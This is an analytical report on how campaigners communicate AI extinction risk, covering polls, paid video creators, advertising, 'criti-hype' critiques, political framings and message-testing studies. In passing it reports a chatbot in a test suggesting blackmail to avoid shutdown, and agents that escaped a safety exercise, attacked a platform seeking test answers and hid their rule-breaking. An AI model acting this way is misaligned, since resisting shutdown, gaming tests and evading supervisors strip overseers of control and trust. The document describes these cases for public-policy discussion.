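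With only 50 people per item, the gap of about 22 points in awareness between The Economist and Fox News is barely larger than chance would usually produce, and the order of the top four is not meaningful. If the participants were as liberal as Wildeford believed, their distrust of Fox News is also to be expected. Conservatives who watch Fox regularly might react quite differently, so this study is not a good reason for a campaigner to turn down an invitation from the network.

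The first question in these surveys, asked before anyone sees a news item, has also given the group a measure of awareness over time. The share of Americans who listed AI, unprompted, among their three likeliest causes of extinction rose as follows, according to the Existential Risk Observatory:

| When the group asked | Listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
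| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The group calls this a rough measure and warns against reading too much into the 34 per cent alone. The latest survey had 300 participants, and people who answer surveys online for money probably hear more about AI than most. Still, the increase is far too large to be chance, and it came before Coxon's resignation. The group suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's reports of rogue systems caused the latest rise.

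YouGov's figure for concern was almost the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. Both results make sense if three years of news led people to think of AI when somebody mentions extinction, but didn't lead many more of them to say they were concerned when a pollster named AI. That would fit McCombs and Shaw's agenda-setting theory.

### Paid creators, films and advertising

A campaigner who places an article in a newspaper depends on an editor and usually gets one day's attention. Several groups have therefore begun paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60 per cent of their work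 be about AI's effects on society.

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. The figures below come from the Inquirer, Lichtenberg and Forlini.

| What people saw | Views |
|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 |
| Sharma's resignation post | about 1 million in two days |
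| One video made with a paid creator | 1.6 million |
| An episode of the science show SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
| Leike's resignation post | 6.1 million |
| A video about AI and "murder" on the YouTube channel Species | 10 million |
| Coxon's resignation post | over 150 million in two days |

Nobody paid for the item with the largest audience, and no campaign could have planned it. But the view counts in the table overstate the attention that posts on X received, because a view there may mean that someone scrolled past a few lines. A person who starts a video has at least chosen to watch it and may stay for twenty minutes.

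Paid creators do not always believe the message. Hank Green, whose SciShow accepted money from ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His doubt may help with viewers who distrust campaigners, but it also means the most popular messenger may give a weaker warning than the sponsor wants.

Creators also have to compete for clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it became a hit. A viewer who later learns that the chatbot was in an invented test scenario may feel cheated and listen less carefully next time.

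Unlike a post or a news report, a film can hold someone's attention for an hour or more. *The AI Doc* is the main recent example, and its trailer prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI systems evade control. The film's effect on opinion will be harder to measure than that of *The Day After*, because people will see it over many months, in cinemas and at home.

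Advertising lets campaigners choose every word. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign with an agency called Don't Panic that included a cinema video and outdoor advertisements in New York. MIRI's chief executive said that companies were racing to build superintelligence and that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it".

In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the advertisement would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the advertisement nor the campaign's website defines superintelligence. The video says that superintelligence threatens everything people love but gives no reason to think so. Viewers already agree that human extinction would be bad, but the advertisement doesn't explain why that should lead them to oppose superintelligence.

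Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*, so the advertisement can appeal to emotion first and give the arguments later. rcc answered that most people judge AI by bad customer-service chatbots and find it absurd that it could become anything like *The Terminator*. Seth Herd thought that almost any advertising was better than none, because the absence of billboards suggests that few people really care.

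Herd has a good case if the aim is to make the issue seem important, since a reminder can do that for someone who already half believes in it. But if the aim is to change minds, rcc's criticism is serious. Chong and Druckman found that repeating a weak argument does little against a strong one, and an assertion with no reason attached is a very weak argument. The AI industry can afford to run a better-argued reply on the same screen. MIRI could fix this by adding a sentence, about five seconds long, explaining that nobody knows how to control a machine that plans better than people do.

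### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The historian Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and produces more of it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. He argues that warning that a product could end humanity also promotes it as the most important product in the world, deserving enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point about office work, since a machine that could wipe out civilisation should also be able to handle e-mail. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

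Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise their value, although Seymour's theory implies that it might.

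Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but that does not answer the objection. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio writes that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Their argument depends on whether the warnings bring the companies money.

Marcus is sure that these warnings attract investment, and writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm rose together, which is that ChatGPT caused both. Investors could see for themselves that hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

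The behaviour of the rest of the industry is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If fear of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most to sell would encourage it. Instead, Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the idea overhyped, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called it "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has compared AI to a microwave oven. Political groups backed by Meta and by OpenAI figures spend millions of dollars attacking "doomers", and the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

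Anthropic may be an exception. Its opponents say that the rules "doomers" want would favour it over its rivals, and a reputation for taking danger seriously could attract customers and staff. The theory also fits the early history of the field better than the present. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, years before it had ChatGPT to impress investors. Public outreach now mostly reaches people who could not start a company, unlike the few wealthy people who heard those early warnings.

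In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) wrote in April that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and that executives had turned to frightening people about their jobs instead. Within five months, several of those executives were calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. They may have returned to their earlier pitch, but it seems at least as likely that the summer's break-outs had alarmed them.

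Some critics worry more about distraction than money. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), accuses AI companies of warning of a danger to humanity to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco firms answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies draw attention away from the present by talking about possible futures.

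Warnings about existential risk do not seem to distract ordinary readers from present-day harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi gave people accounts of the threat to humanity's existence and found that they became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI causes now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the experiment, notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, so they cannot attend to both problems as easily as readers can.

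The critics' complaints about the journalists are better founded. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that interviewers repeated figures such as Hubinger's 10 per cent without asking where they came from. That figure is one expert's personal judgement, not the result of an experiment. Marcus points out that Coxon, who had worked at both companies, could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that whether they are right depends on arguments he had barely set out. A reporter who presents Coxon's testimony about those beliefs as proof that they are true is misleading the audience, even if the danger is real.

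Freethink says reporters should ask who funds the people giving warnings, as well as who employs them. This is awkward for campaigners who think their independence from the industry protects them from being accused of salesmanship, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he thought many were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

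## Which political issues has AI risk been linked to, and how?

A week after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Both attacked AI billionaires and warned of catastrophe. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that two parents also described the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. Other speakers discussed superintelligence operating without human oversight. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, treats these subjects as parts of one problem.

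To connect a familiar complaint to loss of control, a campaigner has to persuade people that companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans, that nobody knows how to make such systems do what their makers intend, and that one of these systems could stop people from correcting it. Most familiar issues help explain only one or two of these points.

### Jobs and economic unfairness

Sanders links AI to job losses more often than anyone. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he warned that AI "could displace tens of millions of workers" and enrich a few billionaires. Elsewhere he has compared the industry's promises with those that companies made about free trade in the 1990s, which he calls a lie (*Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*). Several union leaders joined him at a press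 conference where he asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Bannon has also warned his podcast audience about job losses since at least 2025.

People who link AI risk to job losses have a large audience. In a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 41 per cent of employed Americans were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

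One argument links job loss to loss of control over AI. OpenAI's charter describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that could do any office job, the argument goes, could also do AI research, break into computers or run a company. As employers and governments gave it more to do, people would lose the skills and bargaining power they needed to take decisions back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made part of this argument in remarks quoted in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), saying that democracy relies on the average person having leverage "through creating economic value".

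The argument is right that the same abilities would make a system a rival for people's jobs and a danger to them, but it does not explain why the system would disobey. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer-support jobs by using AI, and its software did what the company wanted. Machines could cause mass unemployment just by being cheaper than workers, but a loss of control requires them to pursue something their owners did not choose. Someone who has heard only about jobs could reasonably ask for retraining or a share of the profits and be satisfied with that.

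Sanders's article does not fill this gap. He asks "How can we rush forward" six times, about jobs, friendship, privacy, democracy, electricity and finally extinction. The extinction question would be just as strong without the first five, because none of them leads to it. On extinction, he relies on quotations from Hinton and another eminent AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, which give readers an elite cue but little explanation. He went slightly further in a Senate speech published by GovInfo. There he moved from job losses to AI that is smarter than people and independent of them, and concluded that humans "could actually lose control over the planet". He still did not explain why a smarter machine would be hard to control.

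### Children and distrust of technology companies

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, as saying that AI companies "rushed to deploy systems which have harmed children". Parents' groups and the American Federation of Teachers support the institute's campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with children, partly because online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories described a loss that parents could imagine, involving a product already in their homes.

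A campaigner can use these deaths to argue that people could lose control of advanced AI. The argument is that engineers train a chatbot but do not write its replies. Its makers never wanted it to encourage a teenager to die, but they could not reliably prevent it, and they released it anyway because their rivals were releasing theirs. They will build the next, stronger system with the same methods and under the same pressure.

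Chatbot harm to children is probably the best of these links to AI risk, because both can involve a system doing something its makers tried to train it not to do. However, some of the harm happens because the chatbot does what the company wanted, as when it is designed to keep children attached to it and they become attached. Engineers have also been able to retrain chatbots after these deaths, so people still need a reason to think that a stronger system might resist retraining.

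Late in 2026, Sanders told the Senate that the government would investigate a manufacturer whose toy injured children, and that any state would close a restaurant that made its customers sick (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). The comparison makes rules on AI sound ordinary. But officials often learn about a bad toy or restaurant because it has hurt somebody, and after an extinction nobody would be left to investigate. Sanders needs to add that the checks on AI have to come before anyone builds a dangerous system.

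Anger at the companies' owners is the part of the message that left and right share most easily. At the assembly, Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Oligarchs are also Sanders's favourite target. In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter, organised by Humans First, asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models. Axios quoted the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public".

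Distrust gives people a reason to doubt a company that calls its own product safe. It is less useful for explaining the risk that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, because people who distrust oligarchs usually fear that the oligarchs will control AI. Sanders favours public ownership of AI, but a publicly owned superintelligence could escape control as easily as a private one. Jon Stokes, who wrote the Blaze Media article and co-founded an AI company, also objects to concentrated power, but he wants to spread the technology as widely as possible, which would create many more systems to keep under control.

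People who distrust AI companies may also dismiss their warnings as a sales pitch, as many on the left do. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous despite the hype, and that unions and regulators should confront it together.

Sanders handled the connection better in September, when he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. He argued that society would be irresponsible to let AI companies continue when their leaders admit they are losing control of their technology (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had escaped a safety exercise. The agents were looking for answers to a test, so the attack does not show that they were seeking power. But they knew they were breaking their supervisors' rules and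 tried to hide it, which gives people reason to worry about AI systems as well as the companies that own them.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Training more powerful AI systems takes huge numbers of chips, which are housed in data centres that need land, electricity and planning permission. If a country stops building data centres, AI development will probably slow down. This makes them an unusually attractive issue for campaigners, because people worried about electricity bills or about extinction can ask for the same thing.

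Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a law on this basis in March 2026. It would stop construction of AI data centres until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in its profits, and that it did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez complained that data centres "inflate electric bills in communities across the country", and Sanders spoke of "the future of humanity". Bannon also opposes data centres and often says they are draining the country's aquifers.

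The two concerns share a remedy, a halt to data centre construction, but are otherwise largely unrelated. Expensive electricity is not evidence that AI is dangerous, and a company could build its own power station, recycle its cooling water and then train whatever system it liked. The bill addresses this by also requiring AI to be safe, but someone opposing a single data centre has no particular reason to demand that. During a halt, companies could also keep training new systems in existing data centres. To stop companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

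Some familiar complaints about data centres are also weaker than they sound. Nearly half of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed new data centres in their area, and only 14 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. Stokes says data centres account for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption. The typical household's electricity bill rose from $114 a month in 2014 to $142 in 2024, but most of that decade came before ChatGPT. Stokes has a commercial interest in AI, and national figures are a poor guide to conditions in a dry county or on an overloaded local grid. He also expects data centres to use far more electricity by 2030. Still, campaigners who exaggerate the water problem give people a reason to doubt their later claims.

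Sanders made a more direct link in December, when a podcast host asked whether he knew that stopping all data centres would cause a recession. He answered that investors should have thought of that before funding a technology whose own leaders "don't know where it's going" (Tangermann, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, 2026). This argument doesn't depend on rising electricity bills, and it is less familiar because it objects to the technology itself rather than to the data centres.

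### Rivalry with China

Sanders and Bannon made opposite proposals about China at the assembly. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off completely, with "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology".

The case for a treaty is that each country hurries because it fears the other will be first, which leaves less time to test AI systems. A system that escaped control would threaten both countries, so both have an interest in slowing down. The argument holds if both governments believe in the danger and each can check that the other is keeping its promise, but both conditions are hard to meet.

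Bannon's plan could also reduce the risk. If Chinese companies need American chips, cutting them off would give the United States a bigger lead, and it could then be careful at home without falling behind. But nothing would force it to be careful. American companies might use the lead to get even further ahead, and China might build its own chips and be less willing to sign any agreement.

Both versions depend on persuading people that the winner of the race might lose control of what it built. Otherwise, rivalry with China is a reason to build AI faster, and opponents of regulation already use it that way. On the day of the assembly, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development, saying "We will lose the race". The day before, Trump had called fears for humanity's existence "a hoax" and said that AI was important for staying ahead of China. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez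 try to counter this argument by describing a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet".

### Religion and human dignity

"We are summoning the demon," Bannon told Stokes, using a phrase Elon Musk had applied to AI in 2014. Bannon also objects to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed their present physical and mental limits, and has called it a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Joe Allen, a conservative writer on the subject, told Salon for *Summoning the demon* (2025) that some of Bannon's biblical language was figurative, but that Bannon meant the charge of blasphemy more literally.

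Other religious conservatives put it less dramatically. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the government of trying "to supplant the human person and our families". Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's principles. Unions make a secular version of the argument, that work is an essential part of human dignity.

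The religious argument is that God made people in his own image, so engineers who try to create a superior mind are taking God's place. They recognise no limits, so they will not stop in time, and their creation will be stronger than they are. Bannon's demon fits the argument about loss of control quite well, because in the old stories a man calls up a demon to get something from it and then finds that he cannot command it. Bannon adds that "it can't be reversed", which is also true of extinction. The main difference is that a superintelligence, unlike a demon, need not be wicked.

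The appeal to dignity has less to do with control. Someone who thinks machines should not replace people will object even if the machines obey every order. Building a safer system would not remove this objection, but the objection also gives no reason to expect a system to escape human control.

The conservative activist Rachel Bovard calls transhumanism a threat to human dignity, but she worries less about superintelligence than about chatbots acting as "portals" for evil. She says she is "not a complete doomer", and she wants the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. Stokes, who is also a Christian, compares talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

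### Science fiction

Sanders told the Senate that "what was once seen as science fiction could soon become a reality". Many advocates have tried to avoid comparisons with science fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people reasonably found the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

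The pseudonymous blogger skluug replies that these critics have misremembered the film. In *The Terminator*, a defence computer called Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, it fights back after its operators panic and "try to pull the plug". It acts to protect itself rather than out of hatred. Similarly, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Skluug thinks a campaigner who insists that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everyone, will seem confused or evasive.

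skluug is right about the plot, and most people already know it, so the film is a quick way to explain why a machine might resist being switched off. It does not explain why Skynet's engineers failed to build a computer that would accept being switched off, which is the harder part of the argument. It also shows a war that humans have a chance of winning. skluug concedes this and says that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator".

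skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how asteroids became a political issue as a precedent. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out while the search for dangerous asteroids was gaining support, and the support lasted. But people had also seen news of a comet striking Jupiter, so the films may have added little.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers most of these issues. The Future of Life Institute brought together unions, religious groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations to write it at a series of workshops. The institute's printed version is dated 26 to 28 January, when the groups met in New Orleans, and they announced the declaration on 4 March.

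In the preamble, the institute warns of a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and decisions. It proposes "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" instead. According to Dawn, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told reporters that AI offers "incredible opportunities" if companies abandon that race. The 33 principles come in five groups.

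| Group | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | an off-switch for powerful systems; no race to superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | no AI monopolies; no government bailouts |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | no exploiting children's emotional attachment; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | no legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
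| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. Six principles, all in the first group, are about keeping control of AI systems. The strongest would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Two others also relate to extinction risk, one on criminal penalties for executives who cause catastrophic harm and one against irreversibly limiting humanity's future. Counted generously, about a quarter of the principles relate to this risk.

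Somebody who feared extinction would want several of these rules, but the text never explains why lives might depend on them. One principle bars companies from designing systems so that they can resist shutdown. Campaigners worried about superintelligence fear that a system will learn to resist shutdown without being designed to, and a company could argue that the principle does not cover this.

The declaration had just over 100 individual endorsers when it appeared. By 5 December 2026 it had 908, along with 313 organisations. The individuals include Bengio, Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader, who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s. The organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

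The range of signatories is impressive, but they agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not show that someone fears superintelligence. In its own statement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, supports the five headings, asks for stronger bargaining rights, and urges people to "recognize the limitations that exist for this technology", which it says cannot replace the knowledge and experience that many jobs require. This view is hard to reconcile with a ban on superintelligence, because people who think AI cannot replace workers in many jobs have little reason to fear that it will replace humanity.

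The organisers also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, of whom 69 per cent supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. That was nearly as many as the 73 per cent who wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. People usually agree with attractive principles when a pollster lists them, so the poll is weak evidence of which ones would decide anyone's vote.

### One claim in three versions

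Suppose a campaigner wants to say that AI companies are racing to build systems they cannot reliably control. The invented versions below express this claim in terms of jobs, children and China.

| Issue | Version | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Companies are racing to give your job to machines that they can't reliably control." | The race and the lack of control | Any sign that a failure could be worse than unemployment or bad work |
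| Children | "Companies that couldn't stop their chatbots from harming children are racing to build far more powerful systems." | The race, and a real example of failed control | The possibility that a stronger system would resist correction |
| China | "America could beat China to superintelligence and still lose, because our companies don't know how to control it." | The race, the lack of control and the power of the system | Any example that people have seen for themselves, and the fact that Chinese companies have the same problem |

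The version about children is the easiest to believe because it starts with something that has happened, but it is also the easiest for a company to answer, by offering parental controls. The version about jobs may leave people angrier with their employer than with the company that built the AI. The version about China stays closest to the original claim, but people who already see AI as a race may conclude that America should build a controllable superintelligence as fast as it can.

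None of the three mentions that anyone might die. The campaigner could add, "A machine that plans better than we do could stop us from switching it off, and it might kill us all." But that sentence is a direct message, and the familiar issue then just introduces it.

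## Do familiar issues persuade people better than a plain warning of extinction?

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared short messages about the risks of AI. They preferred messages about jobs and children most and messages about extinction least. This shows only which messages people preferred when they saw several together, and people can prefer a message that doesn't change their minds. The result therefore doesn't settle whether to link AI to a familiar issue or warn people directly, though campaigners sometimes cite it as if it did. Other researchers have tested direct warnings on their own, and most found some effect.

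### The test that put extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The study used best-worst scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. The 1,063 participants answered 15,945 questions in total, and each message appeared about 3,540 times.

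The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks, then divide by the number of times it was shown. Suppose a message about jobs was shown 3,540 times, and people picked it as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score would be 700 divided by 3,540, or about 0.2. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

The method is good for choosing a slogan, because people who rate slogans one at a time tend to give them all high marks. But the scores only measure how appealing a message is compared with the others in the test, and can't show whether anyone became more worried about AI. In each question, people pick the most and least compelling of four messages, so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four still has to call one the least compelling, and one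 message would come top even if all 18 were useless.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well, and similarly to one another, so their success did not depend on the wording of a single message. Messages about weapons scored modestly. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

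The sample was large enough to make the order of the themes fairly reliable for these 18 messages, but other messages on the same themes might finish in a different order. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which someone says that AI "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. Since one message can change a theme's average that much, three sentences about extinction are weak evidence of how well such warnings work in general.

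In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their abstract says it did worst in every group. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, while the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

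A warning about job loss can also win a message test without leading people to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

People tend to leave out these limits when they pass the result on. For example, *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by someone who works in charity communications, reports that the messages about jobs and children "mobilised best", but nobody in the test signed a petition or rang a representative.

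### Do people dislike the word "extinction"?

People can rank one message below another and still agree with both. In early 2025, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked roughly 2,800 Americans how far they agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from -3 to +3. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2025) reports an average of 1.4 for a statement about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and 1.2 for one about severe dangers from AI. A statement that companies should speed up development averaged -0.3. The familiar concern scored slightly higher than the severe dangers, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between either concern and the case for going faster.

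Another Rethink Priorities report, *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, comes closer to testing talk of extinction. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority.) About 1,400 Americans rated how much they would like movements that gave resources to various causes. Half read about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the other half read about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

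People generally liked the more provocative descriptions of causes less, though the size of the difference varied a lot. For AI, it is hard to tell how much the mention of extinction mattered, because only the milder description offered a remedy. For pandemics, people liked a description that mentioned the destruction of humanity about as much as one about strengthening health systems. Mentioning extinction evidently doesn't put people off every cause, and perhaps it puts them off less when they already accept that the danger is real.

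In a separate Rethink Priorities survey of about 1,200 British adults, AI safety scored 6.00 out of 7 for likeability and "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored 5.95, while longtermism scored 4.75. Respondents were also most interested in learning about global catastrophic risk reduction, with AI safety close behind. The public seems happy for somebody to work on preventing catastrophes, though people can like a cause without being willing to do anything for it.

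Voters also agree readily with populist complaints about AI. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two most popular statements described AI as working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created. Polls like this can help a campaigner find statements that people will agree with, but they don't show that the statements persuaded anybody, because those who agreed may already have held that opinion.

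### What a direct warning does on its own

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether warnings about AI change people's beliefs. The experiments included a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read five about present-day harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

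In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 people, the rise was 0.25, equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

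This is the best evidence that direct warnings affect beliefs, because the groups were large and randomly chosen, and the result appeared twice. Five headlines are also about as much as many people read on a subject in a day. But the effect was small, and people still thought AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than a catastrophe.

Reading longer texts may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans questions about AI before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The researchers left out anyone who did badly on a comprehension test.

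Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that people's answers were ten times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. The factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

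Those enormous numbers are strong evidence that views changed, but they don't directly measure how much. With 97 readers, they imply average changes of very roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would normally call medium and fairly small, respectively.

It is unclear whether the articles changed beliefs about loss of control, which matter most to campaigners. Hou and colleagues asked, for example, whether people might become unable to turn off advanced systems, but they used different statements before and after the reading, which may have hidden a modest change. They found good evidence that the articles did not change how much people expected AI to replace human workers and experts.

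This test, like the Existential Risk Observatory's tests of news items, had no comparison group. The articles also covered several kinds of harm, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the talk of catastrophe.

In the main part of the same study, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as by saying they "think", and others avoided this. The difference had little or no effect on readers' opinions. Campaigners probably don't need to worry about the effect of writing that an AI system "wants" something, at least in a single article.

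### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a much longer direct message. In March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections. One was that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than other kinds of AI would. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

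About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70 per cent.

The median rose by 20 points, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, here the 45th of 89. When that answer moves from one range to the next, the median jumps by 20 points, even if most people have not changed their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

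The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
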